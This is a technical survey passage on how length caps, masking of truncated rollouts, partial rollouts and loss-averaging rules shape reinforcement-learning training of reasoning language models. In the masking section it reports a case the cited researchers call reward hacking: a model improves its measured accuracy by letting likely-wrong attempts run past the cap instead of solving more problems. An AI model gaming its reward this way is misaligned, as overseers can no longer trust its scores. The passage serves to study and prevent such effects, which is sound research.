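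A cap meant only to save computation can have the same effect. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to keep a model's choice of words varied during training, limited responses to 3,072 tokens for lack of computing power. About a tenth of the responses hit the limit at first, but the share soon fell and stayed low. The paper acknowledges that the limit may create "an implicit selection pressure against excessively long generations". Training under a cap should produce this fall, but without a matching run under a higher cap, we can't tell whether the model dropped loops or useful work.

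### Can better training prevent the loss of accuracy?

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that earlier attempts to cap response length lost accuracy because of the training algorithm rather than the cap. They used a simple penalty, giving zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 512 problems per batch.

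The 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Its accuracy rose on all five test sets, though only from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same one Liu, Zhou and colleagues had used, shortened its responses by 77%, and its AIME accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. In their earlier study, under almost the same cap, its accuracy had fallen from 28.9% to 19.2%. The two studies also differed in their rewards and other settings, but the results show that a tight cap does not have to make a model worse than it was before training.

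One of DLER's three changes to the algorithm replaces GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a cap leaves one success among 16 rollouts, that success has an advantage of +3.87. If a second rollout happens to finish correctly just inside the cap, the advantage of each success drops to +2.65. The divisor is calculated from the same few rewards that it rescales, so its random errors do not average out, and the advantages are biased. DLER still subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which a single rollout hardly affects.

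Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the bias to higher reward variance under tight caps. Before training, the average variance of the 7-billion-parameter model's advantages was 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens, 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000. These figures probably describe advantages after GRPO's division, because the variance of rewards that are either 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.25. The division gives every group with mixed results a variance of 1 and every group with identical results a variance of 0. On this reading, the increase would mean that tighter caps produced more groups with mixed results, and would not directly measure the error in the divisor.

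The training curves are more direct evidence. With ordinary GRPO, AIME accuracy kept falling as responses shortened. With division by the batch's standard deviation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar response length.

The recovery was still incomplete, so the team also raised the upper limit in GRPO's clipping rule, which ignores tokens whose importance ratio exceeds that limit. This let the model learn from the tokens that had been ignored. They were only about 1% of the total, but they included many words that begin a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

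The remaining change is to drop groups whose rewards are all the same and sample replacements, as DAPO does. At the start, the model failed all 16 attempts on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every response was too long. Later, it succeeded on all 16 attempts for about 40% of them. Without replacements, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap. With replacements, responses shortened at first and then grew again to use the available space. So part of the shortening under a cap can come from the mix of problems that still produce a training signal.

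When Liu, Dong and colleagues combined their algorithm with other length penalties, including Laser's, they got different balances of length and accuracy but no better trade-off. This weakens, but does not refute, the view that the harm comes mainly from treating long correct answers as failures. Even a good algorithm can learn only from the rewards it receives, and a solution method that never finishes within 4,000 tokens gets no reward under any of these changes.

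Results from a stronger model give some reason for caution. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a cap of 6,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team attributes the drop to the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model. Adding only part of the weight changes to the original model restored the accuracy, but the average AIME response grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013.

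### Easy problems, hard problems and early gains

The choice of problems can decide whether capped training works at all. Wu and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU hours to study methods for shortening reasoning. In their main experiments, rollouts could run to 16,000 tokens but received no reward if they exceeded 4,000. Average length fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 in the first phase of training, then stayed level in the second while accuracy recovered or continued to improve.

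They then divided the training problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Training only on problems that it solved at most half the time made response length collapse and accuracy fall sharply. Wu and colleagues explain that correct answers were too rare, so the length penalty dominated the training signal. Training only on the easier problems was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on the full set. This makes it difficult to use a tight cap to teach harder reasoning, because the problems that most need long responses are the ones where the cap leaves the fewest successes.

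Stopping rollouts at 4,000 tokens gave a better balance of length and accuracy than letting them continue to 16,000 and then scoring the long ones as failures. The rewarded answers were roughly the same, but the failures were shorter with the 4,000-token limit. Wu and colleagues think this made the model less likely to learn that short answers are correct.

An early rise in reward under a cap can also be misleading. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) uses a 4,096-token cap to compare GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method that shortens reasoning. SDPO reached high training scores sooner, probably because more of its responses finished within the cap. GRPO later caught up in training and scored consistently higher on two sets of competition problems, where SDPO levelled off.

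### Does long reasoning return when the cap rises?

Some developers start with a low cap and raise it later. The best-known example is DeepScaleR, which Luo, Tan and colleagues trained in 2025 from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the studies above. They started with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520. They did this to save money. They estimated that copying DeepSeek-R1's training, with responses of at least 32,000 tokens, would take 70,000 GPU hours, while their own run took 3,800. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar schedule for another open model, Skywork-OR1.

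DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. The model card for *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a later model by the same team, reports 33% after the stage capped at 8,000 tokens, 38% after 16,000 and 43% after 24,000. The 8,000-token cap therefore did not prevent later gains. But each stage also added training steps, and the team did not train with a high cap throughout, which would have taken more compute, so the results don't show whether the first stage lowered the final accuracy.

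With a 4,000-token cap, DLER reached 34.4%, about nine points below DeepScaleR, which started from the same model. The runs differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the cap. Still, a model can improve on its starting point and yet learn much less than it could have with a higher cap.

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of raising a cap again in *SIRI*. They smoothly lowered and raised the cap between 16,384 and 8,192 tokens in cycles of 640 steps. They then compared the model at the end of the third decrease with the same model after the cap had risen again.

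| 1.5-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | MATH500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12,333 | 28.2% | 4,745 | 82.4% |
| After third compression | 7,093 | 40.4% | 2,881 | 87.7% |
| After third expansion | 10,049 | 43.6% | 4,633 | 88.4% |

The model regained more than half of the tokens it had lost on AIME 2024 and nearly all of them on MATH500. Accuracy rose too, but on MATH500 it rose by less than one percentage point while length grew 61%, so much of the added text was probably unnecessary. Repeated cycles were hardly better than raising the token limit once. A comparison model that trained at 8,000 tokens and then at 16,000 reached 42.8% on AIME 2024.

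In 2026, Wu and colleagues kept the training limit in place but gave the model up to 32,000 tokens at test time. With Laser's reward, accuracy at that budget first fell and then recovered as training continued, so the early damage was at least partly reversible without raising the training limit. With a harsher penalty, which favours the shortest responses in each group, the model did best at 2,000 tokens but its reasoning collapsed at 32,000, so a larger test-time budget did not restore what that training had removed.

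If answers get longer again after the cap is raised, that is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because a model can write longer answers without returning to the methods it abandoned. A long method can earn reward under the higher cap only if the model still tries it. If training has reduced its use to one attempt in 1,000, only about 1.6% of 16-rollout groups will include it, and the rest will provide no information about whether it now works.

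## Does it help to ignore truncated rollouts, or to finish them later?

Ignoring truncated rollouts helps in some runs and hurts in others. It stops training from penalizing long work, but it also removes some or all of the model's incentive to finish. Finishing the rollouts later avoids both problems, apparently with little loss of accuracy, although the finished text then comes from several versions of the model.

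### What masking changes

Masking a truncated rollout, which developers often call overlong filtering, means leaving it out of the update so that training neither rewards nor punishes it. A system can remove the rollout before or after it calculates the group's average reward. If it removes the rollout afterwards, that rollout's reward still affects the average with which the other rollouts are compared.

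Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three are correct, two are wrong, and three hit the length cap. Correct attempts earn 1 and all others 0. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Treatment | Average reward | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Masking before the average | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
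| Masking after the average | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |

Masking truncated rollouts before computing the average reward makes training optimise the success rate among finished attempts, as cancelling slow rollouts does. A wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.6, and an unfinished one receives none. If the model ran past the length cap in the two attempts it would have got wrong, its measured success rate would rise from 60% to 100% without any more correct answers.

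Masking after the average keeps some pressure to finish. The five finished attempts have an average advantage of +0.225, so the update makes finishing more likely. In general, let $P$ be the probability of finishing and $q$ the success rate among finished attempts. Apart from a common factor of $P$, the expected updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no masking:} \quad & \nabla q + q\,\nabla \log P \\
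\text{masking before the average:} \quad & \nabla q \\
\text{masking after the average:} \quad & \nabla q + (1-P)\,q\,\nabla \log P.
\end{aligned}
$$

The term $\nabla q$ improves the answers that the model finishes, and the term with $\nabla \log P$ pushes it to finish more often. Masking after the average multiplies that push by the share of attempts that are truncated (37.5% in the example), so the push strengthens when many attempts are truncated and almost disappears when few are.

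Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) derive matching results for PPO in *EasyPPO*. PPO's baseline comes from a critic, a network that predicts the reward. Removing truncated rollouts from both the policy update and the critic's training data corresponds to masking before averaging, while removing them only from the policy update corresponds to masking after averaging. The derivation assumes fresh rollouts and an accurate critic.

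### DAPO's filter and its softer penalty

DAPO popularized overlong filtering, arguing in 2025 that a penalty for truncation can punish sound reasoning merely for its length. It added its techniques to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and a softer length penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. Because each technique was tested on top of the earlier ones, the gains might have differed in another order.

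The soft penalty begins before the cap and grows steadily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general form:

$$r \leftarrow r - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{|y| - L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{safe}}}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the length at which the penalty begins, $L_{\max}$ is the cap, and $\lambda$ is the largest penalty for a response within the cap. DAPO's developers started the penalty at 16,384 tokens and let it reach 1 at 20,480. They gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scored 0.5. Even a correct answer just inside the cap scored about 0, well above a short wrong one. The penalty therefore encourages the model to finish without making a long correct answer worse than a short wrong one. It still cannot reward a solution that needs more than 20,480 tokens.

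### Why do the tests of masking disagree?

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared no masking with both kinds of masking in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with responses capped at 8,000 tokens and 16 attempts per problem. In their main run with this cap, about 40% of responses initially exceeded it.

Without masking, the share of overruns fell sharply in the first 100 steps, which accounted for most of the early gain in reward. Accuracy among finished responses also fell over this period, perhaps partly because more attempts at harder problems were finishing within the cap.

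Masking before the average had the opposite effect. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but overall accuracy fell and the share of responses that exceeded the length limit grew steadily. He et al. describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model improves its score without getting better at the task. Masking after the average gave results between the two. All three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 with up to 32,000 tokens, but the one trained without masking used fewer tokens, so the researchers left masking out of their final method.

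Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reached a different conclusion at the same cap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with caps of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and compared masking with no masking at each stage. About 30% of responses exceeded the cap at the start of the 8,000-token stage, where masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and made the model worse at 32,000. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after the last stage, including problems from two versions of the programming test LiveCodeBench (LCB).

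| Training at 32,000 tokens | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| No masking | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masking | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| No masking | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The AIME differences are too small to show much. A single AIME 2024 score has a reported standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming test is stronger evidence. The unmasked model also wrote more concisely and still did at least as well with the 64,000-token limit, so there is no sign that punishing overruns at this stage made it worse at using extra tokens. But every later stage started from a model that had trained with masking. The last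 comparison therefore shows the effect of starting to punish overruns late in training, and the result might have been different if developers had punished them throughout.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the trend across caps. The researchers trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B with caps of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. Many of the responses truncated at 20,000 tokens were repeating themselves and would never have ended, while more of those truncated at 8,000 contained useful reasoning that was cut off. Although punishing repetition does little harm, punishing an unfinished solution can teach the model to avoid a method that works.

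The paper also reports that loops made up a growing share of the instruction-tuned model's truncated responses when training did not mask them, and a smaller, stable share when it did. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that masking helps the model learn when to stop. A simpler explanation might be that a model trained without masking learns to finish its useful reasoning in time, so loops make up more of the responses that still overrun, while masking leaves unfinished reasoning common and the share of loops therefore lower. Counting loops per thousand responses would distinguish the two explanations.

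The kind of rollout that gets truncated can explain why masking helps less as the cap rises. But the share of truncated rollouts can't explain the disagreement at 8,000 tokens, because more responses hit the cap in the Skywork test and masking still brought no lasting gain there. Problem difficulty may have contributed. AceReason's 8,000-token stage used relatively easy problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, while the Skywork team added hard problems to its data. On easy problems, enough attempts finish correctly for the model to keep learning when training ignores the truncated ones. Neither team tested this explanation by varying difficulty and masking together.

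### Newer tests of masking

Experiments from 2026 confirm that masking can lead a model to stop finishing its responses. Zhou, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they masked truncated rollouts in both the policy update and the critic's data, the share of truncated rollouts approached 100%. Reward among the few rollouts that finished kept improving, but overall reward stayed low. They saw a similar pattern on competition mathematics.

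With no masking at all, reward on the programming problems collapsed repeatedly. Masking only in the policy update worked better but was still unreliable, and two of three such runs collapsed in a later check. The best test scores also varied by task:

| Task | Cap (tokens) | No masking | Masking in the policy update only | Same masking, steadier critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended programming | 32,768 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
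| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Web search | 4,096 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

The AIME result shows that masking does not always help under a tight cap. The last column shows results with added changes that stop prompts with highly variable rewards from dominating the critic's training. With those changes, the same masking rule went from the worst of the three AIME results to the best, so some of the harm that researchers attribute to masking may come from a poor baseline. Each score is the best from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

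Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested whether it helps to mask only some truncated rollouts. Their rule applies to programming tasks and leaves the average reward unchanged. It masks a response only if all of the following hold:

- The response has reached the cap.
- The checker has not found it incorrect.
- Its final 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a simple test for loops.
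- A random draw selects it, for example with a probability of 30%.

More masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the cap. Accuracy also peaked earlier and at a lower level than with less masking, then declined. Masking 30% of the eligible responses lengthened the model's output about as quickly as masking every truncated response. Li and colleagues report that selective masking was more stable than either extreme and ended with higher accuracy.

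Their benchmark gains are harder to interpret. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a training cap of 4,000 tokens and a test limit of 8,000, their full method solved 38.7% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 36.3% for a version of DAPO. The full method also chose the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, differently, so the 2.4-point gain doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

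### Does punishing overruns early cause lasting harm?

Masking is worth its risks only if penalizing truncated responses early in training does lasting damage. He et al. ran the comparison missing from the DeepScaleR experiments, training one model with a 16,000-token cap throughout and another with an 8,000-token cap for 540 steps before raising it to 16,000. Both eventually reached about 60% on AIME 2024. The second model's responses began to lengthen as soon as the cap rose, and starting with the lower cap saved about 100 hours over 1,000 steps.

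In AceReason, training first with a low token cap even seemed to help. The 8,000-token stage lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then reached 56.7% with a 16,000-token cap. A model that skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the low cap taught the model to reason concisely, which left it more room for difficult problems later.

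On programming tasks, however, Li and colleagues found that low initial caps reduced the length and variety of responses, and that raising the cap later did not fully restore either. The harm increased with tighter caps and longer training, and beyond a certain point the models hardly recovered.

The starting model may explain the difference. The Skywork and AceReason models had already learned very long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they had an established habit to return to. Li and colleagues mainly used small instruction-tuned models, which may have had less practice at long reasoning before the cap discouraged it. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in task, cap and method. It suggests that developers should be more careful with a low cap when teaching a model long reasoning for the first time.

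### Saving unfinished rollouts and continuing them

Partial rollouts give long attempts more time without making the rest of the batch wait. Gholipour and colleagues describe their use in training Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The training system limits how much text it generates in one step. If a response is unfinished, the system stores the text so far, and the updated model continues it in a later step. This made it practical to train with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

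As with in-flight weight updates, the finished response mixes policies. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first 8,000 tokens of a response and version 11 writes the last 6,000. The probability of generating that response in this way is

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{8000} \pi_{10}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{t=8001}^{14000} \pi_{11}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Neither version would generate the whole response with exactly this probability. Version 11 may also have to continue an approach that it would no longer choose. Training can use all of the text or mask the older part, but masking the older part withholds credit from the opening, where the model often chooses its method.

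*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested partial rollouts in otherwise synchronous training. Each update needs eight responses to each of 32 prompts, or 256 in total. The system starts responses to 64 prompts and stops generating when enough have finished. It saves the unfinished responses and continues them in the next step before starting new ones.

A prompt enters training only when all eight of its responses are complete, so quick and slow attempts at the same problem stay together. This causes little extra waiting because responses to the same prompt vary less in length than responses across a batch. The standard deviation for the same prompt was typically below 1,500 tokens under GRPO and about 2,400 under DAPO, compared with 4,000 to 4,500 for a batch.

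The researchers trained two models on three sets of mathematics problems, with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The table shows how much faster APRIL generated tokens, averaged over the three sets, and how many percentage points AIME 2024 accuracy changed for each set.

| Model and method | Speed gain | DAPO-Math-17k | DeepScaleR | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 31.3% | +0.6 | +1.1 | +8.2 |
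| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 10.8% | −0.1 | +1.2 | +12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 36.9% | +0.4 | −0.7 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 9.1% | +0.7 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

APRIL generated tokens 22.5% faster on average, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points. Two large gains on DeepMath account for most of that improvement, and the median change is 0.65 points. The AIME scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that such scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points for their own model, so most of the changes in the table could easily be noise.

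The 12.8-point gain is probably due more to a weak ordinary run, which scored only 53.5%, than to APRIL. The same model and method reached 68.3% and 66.6% on the other two datasets. Zhou, Li and colleagues report that responses in several ordinary runs suddenly grew until all of them hit the cap, after which scores fell. The 53.5% run may have been one of these. The researchers never saw this growth with APRIL and suggest that slightly stale data made training more stable, but they did not test that explanation separately.

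The results show that continuing old responses need not harm accuracy, at least on mathematics with models of this size. About 40% of the tokens in a typical batch came from earlier steps, although no response spanned more than five versions of the model. In the DORA tests, however, continuing partial rollouts lowered the reward.

Partial rollouts still need a length cap. They reduce the time spent waiting for long responses, so developers can set a higher cap, but without any cap a response stuck in a loop would return to the queue forever.

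### Making the model answer when time runs out

Another option is to interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL. When the reasoning reaches its budget, the system inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and to give its final answer, so that the checker has an answer to score.

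If one of the three truncated attempts in the group of eight now gives the right answer, the average reward rises to 0.5 and that attempt's advantage is +0.5 instead of −0.375. This protects a model that has found the solution but is still checking it, though it gives less protection to a method that produces a usable result only at the very end. It also gives the model less reason to learn when to stop, because the system will stop it anyway.

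Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found that, with a batch size of 768, runs in which 10–15% of responses were truncated usually became unstable and did not recover without intervention. In their ScaleRL run at that batch size, fewer than 5% of responses were truncated for most of training. Replacing the forced answers with a length penalty did not improve performance.

The Skywork and AceReason runs began with 40% and 30% of responses over the cap and still improved, so the 10–15% range is not a general safety limit. A high truncation rate that falls as the model learns to finish is probably less worrying than one that rises late in training. A late rise may also be a symptom of instability rather than its cause, because a model that has started repeating itself will hit the cap more often.

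### Estimating the value of unfinished work

A trainer can also estimate how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed, an idea that predates reasoning models. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish time limits that are part of the task from those that only make training convenient. In the first case, the agent should know how much time remains. In the second, the trainer should add the critic's estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn, rather than treat the cutoff as the end of the task.

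Suppose the critic gives the three truncated attempts in the group of eight success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The average reward becomes 0.55, and their advantages become +0.25, −0.05 and −0.45. Training then encourages the promising attempt and discourages the one unlikely to succeed, whereas masking would treat them alike.

The method depends on how well the critic can evaluate incomplete reasoning and on what it has learned to predict. If every truncated rollout in its training data is scored as zero, it learns the chance of success *before the cap*, so its estimates carry the cap's bias into the update. To learn the value of long attempts, the critic must be trained on some that finish, and partial rollouts can supply those examples.

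*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to language models. Their method calculates advantages from incomplete responses, so the policy can start learning from a long response before it ends. In tests on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter base model, they report better accuracy than existing methods and up to 2.5 times the training efficiency. We can't tell from this overall comparison how well the value estimates preserve long reasoning.

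Value estimates can also help a system decide which attempts to stop. In *ESPO* (2026), the system calculates a running score from the model's token probabilities, stops an attempt when the score crosses a threshold based on the critic's estimate, and treats that attempt as a failure. Gholipour and colleagues report that this saved more than 20% of rollout tokens and reached 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% when the system stopped the same share of attempts at random. The method sometimes stops an attempt that would have succeeded, with a reported false-positive rate of 2.7%.

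The researchers also let stopped attempts run to the end to measure their full length. Their average length closely followed that of ordinary PPO throughout training. The model therefore did not learn to write shorter answers overall, even though the system cut many attempts short and scored them as failures. This is probably because the rule selected attempts for signs of failure rather than for length.

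## How much of a change in answer length comes from the loss formula instead?

Changing only the loss formula can make a model's answers more than 50% longer. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) cancelled a division by response length in the loss of one training method. The average test answer grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another. An effect this large could hide or mimic the effect of a length cap or stale data, so researchers have to check the loss formula before attributing a change in length to either.

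### Three ways to average the loss

The trainer calculates a term for every token, roughly the advantage of its rollout times an importance ratio, and then combines all the terms into one number. Let a group contain $G$ rollouts, let rollout $i$ have $T_i$ tokens, and let $S_i$ be the sum of its token terms. Three rules are common:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{per-response averaging:} \quad & \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{T_i} \\
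\text{token averaging:} \quad & \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i T_i} \\
\text{constant division:} \quad & \frac{\sum_i S_i}{G\,M}
\end{aligned}
$$

The original GRPO averages the token losses within each response and then across responses. DAPO averages them over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") divides their sum by a constant $M$, such as the length cap.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Under per-response averaging, each token of the short answer gets a penalty of 0.01 and each token of the long one gets only 0.001 (leaving out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for both). Training therefore discourages short wrong answers much more strongly, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. If both answers were correct, with an advantage of +1, each token of the short one would get ten times as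 much reinforcement, so training favours short correct answers. The other two rules give every token in the group the same weight.

For fresh rollouts and a fixed baseline, the expected update under per-response averaging is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(y)}{|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(y)}{|y|}\right].$$

Training then maximises advantage per token instead of advantage. This does not uniformly lengthen or shorten answers. If 100-token and 1,000-token answers are both right half the time, the extra reinforcement for short right answers cancels the extra penalty for short wrong ones. A long method that beats the group's average is still reinforced, but more slowly.

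The bias affects answer length when the model has some sign of how an attempt is going. Right answers get shorter because stopping once the answer is found gives a higher advantage per token than checking it again, and wrong answers get longer because continuing a hopeless attempt gives a higher advantage per token than giving up.

The two effects also don't cancel if success depends on length. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to report the objects in dense images, and short rollouts were more likely to succeed early in training. The paper argues that per-response averaging would push the model to report too few objects, so it divides by a constant instead.

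### What the Dr. GRPO experiments found

The concern dates from March 2025, when *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) argued that GRPO's division by length might partly explain why answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model had grown steadily longer during RL. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer as reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, as the formula predicts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar contrast.

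Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length normalization. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, which could also affect answer length.

The name of a training method does not show which rule a run used. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do, including the widely used trl, OpenRLHF and verl.

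*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines another way PPO can dilute the reward, through the setting $\lambda$, which controls how far the final reward reaches back through a response. At the common value of 0.95, the reward's direct effect falls by 5% with each token back from the end, so the total is about 20 times the effect on the last token, however long the response is. Averaging that total over a longer response gives a smaller effect per token, which favours long responses when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

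Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on only its wrong answers or only its right ones, so that the two could not offset each other. Per-response averaging should lengthen the first model's output and shorten the second's. When they limited test answers to 8,192 tokens, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.26 percentage points on AIME 2024, and the one trained on right answers lost 3.75. This suggests that the model trained on wrong answers relied more on long answers.

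With the length bias removed from the loss, the drops were 4.90 and 3.70 points, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 1.51 points to 1.20. On another competition, AMC 2023, it narrowed from 2.35 to 1.68. By this indirect measure, the divisor explains between a fifth and a third of the difference. The changes are small enough that noise could account for much of them, but they don't suggest that the divisor was the main cause.

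### What token averaging does to right and wrong answers

Token averaging treats short and long wrong answers alike, but it ties the balance between right and wrong answers to their lengths. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show this for rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO's advantages then give the right answers in a group the same total weight as the wrong ones, provided that every answer counts once. Token averaging multiplies the weight of each side by its average length, so that

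$$\frac{W_{\text{right}}}{W_{\text{wrong}}} = \frac{L_{\text{right}}}{L_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $W$ is the total weight of one side and $L$ is its average length in tokens.

Suppose two of eight answers are right and average 1,000 tokens, while the six wrong ones average 3,000. Token averaging and constant division both weight every token equally, so under either method the wrong answers have three times the weight of the right ones.

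Balanced Aggregation averages the loss over the tokens of right answers and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers it covers. Two wrong answers in the same group therefore get the same penalty per token, whatever their lengths. But the penalty per token would still halve if every wrong answer in the group doubled in length.

Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, at its peak during training and at the last step.

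| Model and training data | Per-response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

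They conclude that token averaging suits the 7-billion-parameter model and per-response averaging suits the smaller one. Their explanation is that the larger model's answers varied more in length, so giving long answers less weight does more harm, while the smaller model had a wider gap between the lengths of its right and wrong answers.

The results support this only in part. On DAPO-17k, the larger model finished with higher accuracy under per-response averaging, while on Polaris the smaller model reached a slightly higher peak under token averaging. More clearly, token averaging lost the most accuracy between peak and finish in all four settings. These results cover accuracy and stability, so they don't show how much each rule changed answer length.

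### Why GSPO's answers get shorter

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one importance ratio for a whole response instead of one per token, and its gradient still divides by response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a model that reads images and text, changing only the loss. The model's answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

They attribute the difference to the balance between right and wrong answers. In GRPO, right and wrong answers roughly offset each other, so the divisor has little overall effect. GSPO drops a whole response when its ratio moves outside set limits. The limit for wrong answers is tighter, so more wrong answers than right ones drop out of the update. Right answers dominate the rest, and the divisor favours the short ones.

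Liu, Yin and colleagues' method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7% for a 7-billion-parameter base model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. They say the longer answers gave the models more room to explore, but the runs do not separate that benefit from other effects of reweighting the loss.

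Removing the divisor shortened wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiment but lengthened answers overall in this one. The results are compatible because GSPO had already discarded many of the wrong answers that the divisor would have lengthened.

Training data can reverse the trend in answer length even when the loss stays the same. With GSPO, the image-reading model's answers became much shorter when it trained on ViRL39K, a set of science and general reasoning problems. They became longer when the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose problems need more complex reasoning.

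### Does removing the bias make training noisier?

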